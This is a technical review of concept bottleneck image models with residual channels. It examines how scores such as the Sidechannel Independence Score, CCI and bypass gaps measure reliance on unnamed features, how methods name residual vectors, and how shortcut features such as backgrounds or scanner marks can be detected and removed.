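Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that the residual mostly corrects mistakes by comparing predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the residual switched on and off. They grouped the images by the bottleneck's confidence and measured, for each group, how often the bottleneck's label was correct and how often the residual left it unchanged. Both rates were high when the bottleneck was confident. If every change corrected a mistake, the residual would have changed about 16% of the labels on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy by 16 percentage points.

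The check suggests that the residual did not override concepts that already gave the right answer. It cannot rule out shortcuts, because they also correct mistakes while their correlation lasts. On the shifted data in the MetaShift scenario, where the residual lowered keyboard accuracy from 0.62 to 0.40, it must have changed correct predictions to wrong ones for at least 22% of the keyboard images.

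Because the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggested that later work limit it explicitly.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra turned the switch-off test into a score for any model with a residual channel. In default mode, the model computes its unnamed information z from the input as usual. In bottleneck mode, a fixed distribution p(z), which does not depend on the input, replaces p(z | x) in their general formula:

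p(ȳ | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same label:

SIS = E[ 1(yₓ = ȳₓ) ]

Here 1(·) equals 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ. A higher score means less reliance on the residual. In the bird example, the SIS is 93.2% overall but only 40% for waterbirds on land.

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of an estimate from n test images. The chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points either way. An interval as narrow as theirs would require about 4,600 images. For a subgroup of 50 images, the margin is 19 points.

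They tested five designs. In the concept residual model, a neural network takes the concepts and an unnamed embedding as input. The linear residual model replaces that network with a linear layer. The third design is the concept embedding model. In the last two, a logical rule over the concepts determines the label. The residual generates the rule for each image in one of these designs and selects it from a learned list in the other.

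One task used CelebA, with facial attributes as concepts and "male", "young" and "attractive" as labels, which the concepts do not fully determine. The other task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, which are enough to determine the sum.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both tasks. On the addition task, this was true even of models whose label predictor could have computed the sum from the digits alone, so a low score does not imply that the concepts lack information. The designs with simpler label predictors, however, could be accurate only by relying on the residual. This changed for one of the rule-based models when Debot and Marra gave it better rules, taken from a decision tree.

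The SIS also differs from the completeness score that Havasi and colleagues had proposed, which estimates how much of the available label information the concepts contain:

τ = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Debot and Marra point out that τ can equal 1 for a model whose label depends entirely on the residual, provided the residual only repeats information in the concepts. This matters for shortcuts in data like TravelingBirds, where a complete set of concepts also determines the scene in training. A model that used only the scene could therefore have a completeness near 1 on biased images. Its SIS would be close to zero, because removing the scene would change almost every label.

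### Using the score as a training penalty

Debot and Marra also added a penalty to the training loss, equal to a weight β times the difference between the label probabilities with the residual on and with it off. A larger β pushes the model to make the same prediction in both cases.

On CelebA, the most accurate linear residual model reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Debot and Marra inspected the model's weights for the label "young" and found that many of the largest were on unnamed units without the penalty, while the large weights were on concepts such as gray hair with it. These weights show which inputs the label predictor uses, but not what the unnamed units measure. The penalty also made corrections to concepts more effective across the designs.

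The test itself may account for part of the gain in independence. The penalised models learned their own replacement value for z during training, while the others received an average that some may never have encountered.

During training, Debot and Marra rounded every concept prediction to yes or no and did not train the concept predictor on the label error. Without these precautions, a model under the penalty could move label information from the residual into the concept scores, which would improve its SIS even though it still used the shortcut. The penalty treats every use of the residual alike. Debot and Marra did not test the models on data in which the spurious correlation was broken, so the experiments leave open whether the penalty removes shortcuts.

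### Residual dropout and concept importance

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces CREAM, a concept bottleneck model in which a user specifies how concepts relate to one another and to the labels. An optional side channel supplies information that the concepts lack. During training, CREAM switches off the whole channel at random with probability p. The label predictor therefore learns to work without the channel, so an auditor can later switch it off without giving the predictor unfamiliar inputs.

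The paper measures reliance by Concept Channel Importance (CCI). Let v be the amount by which the prediction loss falls when the model receives the concepts c, the side channel z, or both. The importance of each channel is the average of what it contributes alone and what it adds to the other:

φc = ½ [ v(c) + v(c, z) − v(z) ]

φz = ½ [ v(z) + v(c, z) − v(c) ]

CCI = φc / (φc + φz)

If the concepts alone lower the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.3 and both together by 0.8, then φc is 0.55, φz is 0.25 and the CCI is 0.69. The paper recommends keeping the CCI above 0.5, where the concepts matter more than the side channel. It also reports how much accuracy falls when each image receives another image's concepts or side-channel values.

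| Task | CCI | Accuracy lost by shuffling concepts (points) | Accuracy lost by shuffling the side channel (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, incomplete concepts | 0.80 | 59 | 35 |
| Clothing, complete concepts | 0.94 | 72 | 3 |
| Bird species | 0.96 | 72 | 1 |
| Smiling faces | 0.92 | 30 | 1 |

The first row shows how little a CCI above the 0.5 threshold guarantees. The CCI is 0.80, yet shuffling the side channel lowers the model's accuracy from 92% to about 57%, close to the 60% that a classifier reached with the true concepts. The concept "tops" narrows a garment down to T-shirt, pullover or shirt, and the model needs the side channel to distinguish among the three. The concepts therefore account for most of the fall in the loss, but not for the final prediction among these classes. If pullovers had a different background in the training photographs, the side channel could use it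 without any change in the CCI.

More dropout raised the CCI, and models with almost no dropout scored below 0.5. The paper suggests a default dropout rate of p ≈ 0.8. The shuffling test was stricter than the CCI. On the incomplete clothing data, it showed models relying more on the concepts than on the side channel only once the dropout rate reached about 0.75, compared with 0.3 on the complete data. On the bird data, removing 55% of the concepts hardly changed accuracy. With p = 0.8, the CCI stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% of the concepts removed, but with p = 0.1 it fell below 0.5 once about 40% were removed.

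Dropout trains the model to predict as well as it can from the concepts alone. It does not discourage the model from using the side channel when that channel is on, and on incomplete data CREAM stayed about as accurate as an ordinary network even with p close to 1. Debot and Marra similarly found that dropout on CelebA raised the SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. A shortcut that improves training accuracy would probably survive dropout.

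Effective corrections don't prove independence either. A model may respond strongly to its concepts and still keep much of the label information in its residual, and Marcou and colleagues designed their model to do both.

In some designs, a perfect score for the contribution of concepts follows from the way the model is built. The language model of Madsen and colleagues divides its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a leftover term. When they removed the leftover term, the measured contribution of concepts rose to 1.0, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, was about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and they kept the term. The 1.0 included the contribution of the unknown concepts, so unnamed information was still reaching the output.

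### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, first measured how well the bird concepts alone can identify a species. The best classifier they trained on the photographs' true concept annotations reached 37.5% accuracy, while concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%. They treat 37.5% as a rough reference, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and yes-or-no labels omit visible detail.

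Most bottlenecks train on species-level labels, which give every photograph of a bird species the same concepts. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases, partly because a bird's legs or tail may be out of view. A model that matches the species-level labels almost perfectly must therefore infer some concepts from the species.

The additional label information can bypass the concept scores through a residual channel, or it can be encoded in the scores themselves, which is called leakage. To detect bypassing, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier, or probe, on the concept scores of a finished model. The bypass gap is the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

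| Model | Concept labels in training | Model's accuracy (%) | Probe on concept scores (%) | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding model | per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary CBM | per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary CBM | per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 |

Only the concept embedding model has a residual channel, which consists of the vectors that accompany its concept scores. A probe on those vectors reached 75.0% and 68.6%, so they contain most or all of the information missing from the scores. The probe tests the residual directly, but it shows only that the vectors contain information useful for predicting species, not which visual features supply it.

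An ordinary CBM cannot bypass its concept scores, so its 3.6-point gap is best read as an indication of the method's error. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may arise because the label predictor and the probe learned in different ways. Given this error, the 15.3-point gap for the embedding model is more convincing than the 7.2-point gap.

The bypass gap uses a new probe, so it shows whether the concept scores contain enough information to match the model. Unlike the switch-off test, it does not show whether the model uses them. A residual that duplicates the concepts can dominate the prediction and leave no gap. The completeness score has the same weakness, so both measures could fail to detect the scenery shortcut in TravelingBirds.

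Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the body part to which a concept refers. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than blurring a random area did, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A person reading that score would not learn why the label had changed. The residual may have caused the change, but so may the scores of other concepts, which this test did not track.

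Their remaining experiments concern leakage through the concepts in models without a residual. A probe on the concept scores reached 72% accuracy when each score could depend on the whole cropped bird, 43% when it depended on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, 32% with 17 × 17 and 16% with 9 × 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%, which explains some of the probe's decline. Training the 33-pixel model's concept predictor on the label error as well raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

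Even with small patches, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often responded to the head when the labels were species-level, because the head is a good guide to the species. Such a model would have a perfect SIS, since it has no residual to switch off, even though its "wing colour" score would not be based on the wing. The audit did not change the backgrounds, so it does not establish how much of the accuracy came from them.

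### Accurate labels from meaningless concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied post-hoc bottlenecks without a residual channel and replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and banks of named concepts did only slightly better than random banks of the same size.

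If the embeddings vary in only m independent directions, m random projections are enough to reconstruct them, so the label predictor can recover the original network's answer. Similarly, the random letter strings of Tapli and colleagues worked because two linear layers can act as one classifier on the embedding.

To expose such concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, and a known correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes. They compared a learned label predictor with this fixed rule, which cannot adapt.

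| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with learned predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on images that look different from the task | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Object detector | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Guessing would give about 0.03. Random errors did little harm because they averaged out in training, but systematic errors do not average out. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that marks "boat" whenever it detects water. A concept learned from those labels would be called "boat" but contain a background shortcut.

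This limits what an auditor can infer when the bottleneck performs well with the residual turned off. A PCBM-h with a very large concept bank could have a high SIS because its concept scores already carry most of the information in the embedding, including shortcuts. The auditor needs a separate check that the concepts mean what their names suggest, such as the fixed rule or the blurring test.

### What a score can tell an auditor

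If the concepts pass that check, a high SIS limits the damage the residual can do on data like the test set. Accuracy with and without the residual can differ by at most 1 − SIS. In a subgroup that makes up a share q of the data, the residual changes at most (1 − SIS)/q of the predicted labels.

This limit is weak for small groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images. In test data with the same proportions, the residual could change every label in that group and the SIS could still be as high as 98.8%. The auditor should therefore compute the score for each known subgroup and look through the images whose labels change. The auditor should also repeat the measurement for a new scanner or hospital, since the residual may take values it never took before.

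No score computed on biased data can distinguish a shortcut from an unknown concept. Two chest X-ray models might differ only in their residuals, with one residual measuring a narrowed windpipe and the other detecting a hospital's stamp. Suppose the two features occur in exactly the same patients in the test data. If both residuals return the same values, they affect the predictions in the same way, so the SIS, the CCI and the bypass gap are identical for the two models, even though the model that relies on the stamp will fail when the stamp disappears.

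A low SIS therefore does not show that a model is faulty. When important concepts are missing, a useful residual should change many labels, and a penalty that forces it to change fewer would remove useful features such as the windpipe along with shortcuts such as the stamp. Saralajew and colleagues likewise want to identify where additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts, rather than remove every source of it. This requires either test data in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label or a way to determine what the residual encodes.

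## Can the contents of a residual be given names?

Researchers can attach words to many of the directions a network uses, and some of the published names describe an image's setting, watermark or quality. But most of the methods train new vectors that lie closer to words, or discard whatever the words cannot express, instead of naming what an existing residual contains. None of the teams below planted a known shortcut to test whether their method would name it, so the evidence comes from how the methods work and from the names in their figures.

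### Res-CBM: replacing unnamed vectors with words

The residual in PCBM-h is one linear layer over the whole embedding, with no separate parts to name. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces Res-CBM, a method whose residual has such parts. It trains a small set of unnamed vectors to supply what the named concepts miss, then replaces them one at a time with vectors close to words.

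Res-CBM relies on CLIP, whose image and text encoders share one embedding space, so the text embedding of "striped" can serve as a concept vector without any labelled images. Shang and colleagues took candidate nouns and adjectives from scene graphs, which list the objects in photographs with their attributes and relationships. The starting concept bank contains the candidates that also appear in a general concept library or that ConceptNet links to the classes.

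Let W hold the vectors of the named concepts and U the unnamed vectors. The prediction is

ŷ = g(W h(x)) + r(U h(x))

Training makes two updates on each batch of images. The first trains g to predict the label from the named concepts alone. The second freezes g and trains r and U to reduce the remaining label error.

Naming then proceeds in rounds:

1. Delete one unnamed vector from U and add a new vector v to the concept bank. The new vector starts at the average of the named concept vectors, plus some noise.
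2. Train v and the label predictor to minimise the label error plus α times a similarity loss, which is 1 minus the average of the M largest cosine similarities between v and the candidate words.
3. Freeze these parts and retrain the remaining unnamed vectors.
4. Name v after the candidate word it most resembles, and repeat until no unnamed vectors remain.

Shang and colleagues obtained the best results with M = 5 and α = 0.1. The new vectors did not closely resemble any word when α was much smaller, and ended up near words that were less useful for the task when it was larger.

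Adding 10 concepts brought accuracy to 0.880 on CIFAR-10, and adding 15 brought it to 0.679 on CIFAR-100. PCBM-h scored 0.876 and 0.668 with the same image encoder, so a few named vectors matched its unnamed residual. The gains were larger where the starting concept bank was poor. Accuracy rose from 0.790 to 0.898 on a set of animal photographs and from 0.436 to 0.662 on a set of fruit images.

Res-CBM would identify a shortcut only if a candidate word was close to it. A list taken from descriptions of whole photographs should cover common backgrounds such as grass, but probably not faint scanner noise. The name also does not describe the deleted vector, because v does not start from that vector. If the deleted vector responded to a shortcut with no matching word, the remaining unnamed vectors could come to respond to it instead, until the procedure had deleted them too. The finished model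 might then rely less on the shortcut, but no one would learn that the residual had contained it.

The new vector v can also differ from the embedding of the word that names it. The similarity loss draws v towards several words at once, and the published equations use v itself, not the embedding of the nearest word. The difference between the two can carry information that the name omits.

### HybridCBM: generating a phrase for each vector

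A fixed list limits what Res-CBM can find. In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) trained a language model to turn CLIP embeddings back into text, so it can write phrases that appear on no list. They trained it on about 1.7 million phrases and 570,000 image-phrase pairs.

HybridCBM has two concept banks, equal in size by default. One holds phrases that GPT-3.5 wrote about each class, and the other holds trainable vectors, which the translator puts into words after training. Besides the label error, three losses shape these vectors. A class-matching loss draws each vector towards the images and the name of one class. A diversity loss keeps the vectors different from one another and from the written phrases. An alignment loss makes the vectors as a group resemble the embeddings of those phrases.

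Liu and colleagues removed these losses to see what each contributed. They asked GPT-4o whether the top five concepts for an image were at all related to it.

| Losses used to train the vectors | Accuracy (%) | Names that GPT-4o judged relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label error only | 84.60 | 0.05 |
| Plus class matching | 84.36 | 34.8 |
| Plus diversity | 84.29 | 34.1 |
| Plus alignment | 84.54 | 46.2 |

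Vectors that learned only from the label (first row) were as accurate as any others, but the translator produced almost no usable names for them. A residual such as the one in PCBM-h also learns only from the label, so its directions would probably be just as hard to translate. The extra losses produce readable names by changing the vectors, so those names do not show what the unconstrained vectors had learned.

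For comparison, GPT-4o judged 48.5% of the phrases written by GPT-3.5 relevant, so the learned names came close to that standard. But GPT-4o only had to decide whether a phrase had some relationship with the image, which is a lenient test. A phrase naming the background would pass, and so might one stating a fact about the species that no photograph could show. A second check asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fitted one of the classes, so an accurate name for an irrelevant background could fail. Neither check tests whether the vector responds to what its name describes.

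HybridCBM could represent a shortcut more freely than Res-CBM. Its class-matching loss might encourage one, since a vector can resemble the images of a class by responding to their usual background. The translator's output may or may not include the background, depending on the captions and descriptions it was trained on.

### PCBM-ReD: decomposing the network's own representation

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) starts from the features the image encoder already computes. Its method, PCBM-ReD, first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, one language model describes the 20 training images that activate it most, and a second summarises the descriptions into ten candidate names.

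The second model then scores every name from 1 to 10 for its usefulness in the task, and Gong and colleagues keep the names that score above 6. The instructions, in an appendix to *Concepts from Representations*, tell the model to avoid shortcut features such as unrelated backgrounds. In an example with birds, "white bellies" scores 8 and "aquatic environment" scores 3, so the method finds and names a possible background shortcut, then drops it from the list.

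From the surviving names, a greedy procedure picks concepts whose text embeddings best reconstruct the image embeddings. PCBM-ReD then writes each image embedding as

h(x) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ + ε

where the cⱼ are the text embeddings of the concepts, the weights wⱼ serve as concept scores and ε is the remainder. The method discards ε and trains a linear label predictor on the rest. Over 11 datasets it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full embedding.

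The finished model in this design has no residual channel, so a shortcut that existed only in ε would disappear. A shortcut can still survive in the sum, because removing a concept's name from the list does not remove its information from the embedding. In an invented two-dimensional example, let "white belly" be (1, 0), "webbed feet" be (0, 1) and "aquatic environment" be (0.6, 0.8). If a user drops the third concept, water in an image still adds 0.6 to the "white belly" score and 0.8 to the "webbed feet" score. The label predictor can infer the presence of water from those two scores, although a person reading them would see only features of a bird.

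This is a practical concern at the published settings. CLIP's embedding has 768 dimensions in the main experiments, and Gong and colleagues tried values from 650 upwards for the number of concepts per image. Without any training on labels, the reconstructed embeddings averaged 69.73% classification accuracy, compared with 69.69% for the originals. Nearly all the information that CLIP uses therefore survived the reconstruction, probably including information about backgrounds.

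### Bottlenecks without predefined concepts

Two other methods find the network's directions first and treat words as optional. Neither examined a residual channel.

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a trained network's features into directions, or concepts, and represents each one by the image crops that activate it most. The model keeps only the strongest concepts for each photograph. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it kept an average of 42 of 3,000 concepts and reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network.

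Crops can reveal a shortcut that nobody has a word for. If the top crops for a "waterbird" direction all show waves, a reader will notice. But crops can mislead when a direction responds to something subtle across the whole image. In the bird experiment by Wang and colleagues, where image noise was the shortcut, the crops for a noise direction might look like grainy birds. Some directions also mix several things. Schrodi and colleagues inspected 100 randomly chosen directions and judged that 12 of them were mixed in this way.

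Schrodi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to name the crops, and found many of its descriptions poor. It labelled one set "motorcycle racing", although the crops included a baseball player and a cyclist. They suspect that the concept is safety equipment. It labelled another set "ocean textures", although the crops looked more like a starry sky.

The second method comes closer to identifying what a bottleneck is missing. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinary network as a "teacher" and builds a bottleneck that imitates it, one concept at a time. In each round, it computes the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts do not explain. It then searches the image regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck, and adds the direction that best accounts for the unexplained part. On a ten-class task, it selected about 34 concepts from a dictionary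 of 8,192.

Because there were so few concepts, Stammer and colleagues could name them with a method that takes more work per concept, in which an automated agent generates or edits images and observes how the concept responds. They warn that a bottleneck will reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses, and that the method cannot find a feature missing from the dictionary. An auditor could in principle use the output of a residual as the teacher and run the same search, though Stammer and colleagues did not try this.

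### Names that may describe shortcuts

The figures in these papers show only a small selection of concepts, but several of the names refer to something other than the object.

| Source | Class or task | Published name | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Honeybee | "nectar" | Flowers around the bee |
| Liu and colleagues | Baklava | "a food is arranged on a large platter" | How people serve the dish |
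| Gong and colleagues | Deer | "blurry animal with antlers" | Image quality |
| Gong and colleagues | Bird | "animal perched on a wooden post" | Surroundings |
| Gong and colleagues | Cycling | "a person riding a bicycle on a paved path" | Surroundings |
| Gong and colleagues | Aircraft model | "a turboprop plane with a red, white and blue livery" | The airline's paint |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Graduation cap | "digital watermarks" | Marks added to the photograph |
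| Stammer and colleagues | Skin lesions | "thin dark body hairs on pale skin" | Skin around the lesion |

A residual vector with a reasonable name could still encode a shortcut. Res-CBM added "nectar" to help distinguish honeybees from dragonflies, and Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from the centre of flowers. Nectar is hardly visible in a photograph, so the vector may respond to the flower instead. If so, it would fail on a honeybee at a hive or a dragonfly on a flower.

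An airline's paint is a clearer case, since another airline can fly the same model in different colours. The name "blurry" is harder to interpret because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the word may describe the whole dataset rather than a cue specific to deer. The names in the table that describe surroundings all passed a filter designed to reject unrelated backgrounds, perhaps because each also mentions an animal or a person.

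Other names cannot describe what the vector measures. HybridCBM's translator gave the name "lays 4-6 white eggs" to a vector that contributed to the model's prediction for a photograph of a Laysan albatross. Eggs are not a visible feature of the bird, and albatrosses lay only one at a time.

None of the teams tested whether accuracy fell when these features changed, so the table lists only suspected shortcuts. None of the names in it refers to a hospital stamp or a scanner.

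### Why a shortcut can stay hidden

**The vocabulary has no word for the feature.** Res-CBM always returns the nearest candidate, even if no concept on its list fits. A text generator can describe more things, but it learned from existing descriptions, and few captions mention sensor noise or image compression.

A shortcut may be impossible to name because the image-text model cannot represent it. Gong and colleagues note that an image encoder may fail to capture some features, such as colour or spatial relationships. If CLIP's image embedding contains no trace of a shortcut, a residual built on that embedding cannot use it. But the residual may use a shortcut that CLIP cannot name if the image encoder captures the feature and the text encoder has no matching direction. The same problem can arise when an auditor uses CLIP to name the features of a different network, which may detect things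 that CLIP does not.

The nearest word to a residual can be misleading because two things can look alike, or appear in the same photographs, without meaning the same for the task. A name based on the most activating images may also reflect coincidences in them. If all of those images show a dog on a lead, the name may mention only the dog, even if the residual responds to the lead.

**The shortcut is spread over many directions.** Suppose a residual has 100 unnamed vectors at right angles to one another, and the shortcut's direction is an equal mixture of all of them. Each vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the shortcut, so its name depends mostly on the other 99% of its squared length. But a label predictor can recover the shortcut exactly by giving each vector a weight of 0.1. An auditor could therefore read 100 plausible names and miss the shortcut. Also naming the weighted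 sum that the label predictor uses for each class would be a better check.

### A hypothetical scanner pattern

Suppose a hospital uses one scanner for patients with suspected lung disease, and that scanner leaves a faint mesh of lines on every X-ray. A residual vector comes to respond to the mesh. The list of candidate names contains medical terms but nothing about scanners, so the closest entry is "reticular pattern", radiologists' term for a net of fine lines in the lungs that can be a sign of scarring.

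Let the embedding of "reticular pattern" be w = (1, 0) and the direction of the scanner's mesh be s = (0.30, 0.95), so their cosine similarity is 0.30. Training pulls the new vector towards w because of the similarity loss, and towards s because the mesh predicts the label. The vector settles at v = (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to w is 0.80, so an auditor accepts the name "reticular pattern".

The similarity between v and the scanner's mesh is 0.81. If one unit of real scarring moves the embedding by w and one unit of mesh moves it by s, both raise the concept score by about the same amount. A doctor who reads "reticular pattern: high" on a scan from that machine can't tell from that score whether the lung is diseased or healthy. The name makes the shortcut harder to notice than it was in an unnamed residual, because it gives the doctor a medical reason to trust the score.

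### How to test a name

Accurate predictions do not confirm the names, since bottlenecks with random vectors can also predict well. Human approval is weak evidence too. Gong and colleagues collected 39 survey responses on whether their explanations were visible in the image, described it faithfully and had a causal link to the prediction. The full method scored best overall, but the volunteers compared words with pictures and could not see what the vectors measured.

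Editing the image directly tests whether a vector's name fits. Schrodi and colleagues removed a saw blade from a photograph, and the similarity between the image and the "saw blade" concept fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. When they removed an ostrich's head and neck, three concepts for those parts dropped out of the five strongest. These results support the names, although they come from a few chosen images. A stronger test would also erase an unrelated region of the same size, to check whether any damage to the image lowers the score.

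The scanner example shows why an auditor needs to edit more than the named feature. Adding real scarring to an X-ray would raise the score and appear to confirm "reticular pattern". To expose the problem by editing, the auditor would have to add the mesh to an image of a healthy lung or remove it from an image of a diseased one, which requires thinking of the rival explanation first. Comparing images of the same patient from two scanners could also expose the problem, without editing.

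Even an agent that runs such experiments can choose the wrong name. In Stammer and colleagues' work, the agent named one concept after a fuel nozzle and a car's fuel inlet, but several of the concept's top images showed handle-like parts that more plausibly belonged to a chainsaw. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person review the names before anyone relies on them.

A name should also make it possible to predict how the concept behaves on new data. Stammer and colleagues tested this on text. One language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and a second model used only that description to predict the concept's activation on other documents. When the teacher was a trained classifier, the predicted and actual values correlated at 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for medical abstracts. With a weaker teacher, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.15. A similar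 score for the proposed name of each unnamed unit in an image model's residual would show how much of the unit's behaviour the name leaves unexplained. A shortcut could remain in that unexplained part.

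## Does removing a named shortcut make the model more robust?

Removing a named shortcut can make the model more or less robust, depending on the method. Deleting a background concept from a small bottleneck often lowered accuracy on the birds whose backgrounds had misled the model, while retraining the model against the concept usually raised accuracy on those birds. Most of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds data and from models without a residual channel. One method keeps a residual network for samples that its rules cannot explain, but nobody has examined which features that network uses.

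### Routing images to rules or to the residual

That method is Ghosh and colleagues' mixture of interpretable experts. Over several rounds, selectors send each image either to a rule-based model, called an expert, or on to a residual network. The image encoder stays fixed throughout.

In round k, the selector outputs πᵏ(c), the probability of sending an image with concept scores c to expert gᵏ. Ghosh and colleagues train the selector and the expert together to minimise the expert's average loss on the images it receives. They also set a minimum coverage, the share of images that the selector must send to the expert, which was 20% for each of six experts on the bird data. Without this minimum, the selector could keep the loss low by sending the expert only a few easy images.

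An image reaches a later expert only if the earlier selectors let it through. In training, it therefore counts towards expert k with weight

πᵏ(c) · (1 − π¹(c)) · … · (1 − πᵏ⁻¹(c))

If the first selector outputs 0.3 and the second 0.8, the image counts towards the second expert with weight 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. At test time, each image goes only to the expert whose selector is the first to output at least 0.5.

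The experts can use different rules for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rule included a solid belly pattern, another's included a multicoloured back, and a third's included grey legs.

In the mixture, the final residual network labels only the images that no expert handles, so a shortcut in it can affect only those images. They tend to be hard images, which the original network also classified poorly. The residual in PCBM-h, by contrast, adds a term to every prediction and can correct the bottleneck's mistakes.

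### Detecting the background

In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the mixture to repair a network by detecting the shortcut, eliminating it and verifying that it is gone. They tested the procedure on Waterbirds, where the land backgrounds are forest and bamboo and the water backgrounds are oceans and lakes. Their biased network recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land.

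To find the cause, they extracted experts from the biased network and read their rules. The rule for a waterbird that the network had mistaken for a landbird included "forest". That concept could appear only because the concept bank included backgrounds, so a bank limited to bird parts would have left the shortcut unnamed. They also read only the experts' rules and did not examine the residual network, so they would have missed a shortcut that affected only the leftover images.

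### Subtracting the background from the features

For the elimination step, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a technique from Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*. Metadata here means any extra information about an image, such as its background or the scanner that produced it. The technique adds layers that estimate how much of each feature the metadata explains and subtract that part. With f for a feature's values across the training images and X for their metadata, the layer fits

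f = Xβ + r

and passes only r to the next layer. (This r is the remainder of a regression, not a residual channel.) Ordinary least squares gives β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf.

Subtracting the effect of the metadata can also remove information about the label, because the metadata for any shortcut correlate with the label. Suppose y is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, x is 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If a feature equals 2y + x, regressing it on x alone gives a slope of 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, which includes most of the bird's effect. Subtracting 2.8x leaves 0.2 for a waterbird on water and −0.2 for a landbird on land, so the feature barely separates the two most common groups.

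Lu and colleagues avoid this by including the label in the regression:

f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r

The slope for the background is now 1. The layer subtracts only Xβ_X, which leaves 2y, the part of the feature that responds to the bird.

Because the correction is linear, a single layer can leave nonlinear traces of the background. The correction also needs a good estimate of β from each batch of training images. *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) reports that the original technique works when batches are large, while a version that learns β through a penalty gives consistent results at every batch size.

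### Verifying the repair

After fine-tuning, Ghosh and colleagues trained new concept detectors on the repaired network and extracted new experts. The rules they show no longer include backgrounds. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the method gives experts only concepts that a detector can predict with at least 70% accuracy. The background concepts had fallen below that threshold, so the new rules could not have included them. A background that a detector predicts with 65% accuracy would disappear from the rules even though the features still held some information about it. The residual network takes those features as input directly, without the threshold.

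Accuracy is better evidence. The table compares the repaired models with other methods on Waterbirds, using the figures that Ghosh and colleagues report.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Information needed beyond bird labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0 | 63.7 | None |
| Extra weight on rare groups | 96.3 | 76.2 | Group of each training image |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | None for training |
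| GroupDRO | 91.8 | 90.6 | Group of each training image |
| Repaired network | 95.0 | 94.4 | Concept labels, including backgrounds |
| Experts from the repaired network | 91.0 | 93.7 | Same as the repaired network |
| Experts plus residual | 90.2 | 92.1 | Same as the repaired network |

GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.) concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") trains a model, then gives extra weight in a second round to the training images the model got wrong. It therefore needs no background labels in training, although people often use them to choose its settings.

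The repaired network has the highest worst-group accuracy, but the comparison with GroupDRO may be unfair. The published formula for metadata normalisation also subtracts Xβ_X at test time, using the β stored from training, so the background of every test image must be known. If Ghosh and colleagues followed that formula, their network used information at test time that GroupDRO does not.

The last two rows list worst-group accuracies higher than the average, which is impossible. The 93.7% and 92.1% probably describe waterbirds on land, which was the worst group before the repair and may no longer be. In that case, the true worst-group accuracy of the experts plus residual is at most 90.2%, slightly below GroupDRO's. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghosh and colleagues report expert accuracies of 89% to 91% for waterbirds on the two backgrounds, which also do not match the table.

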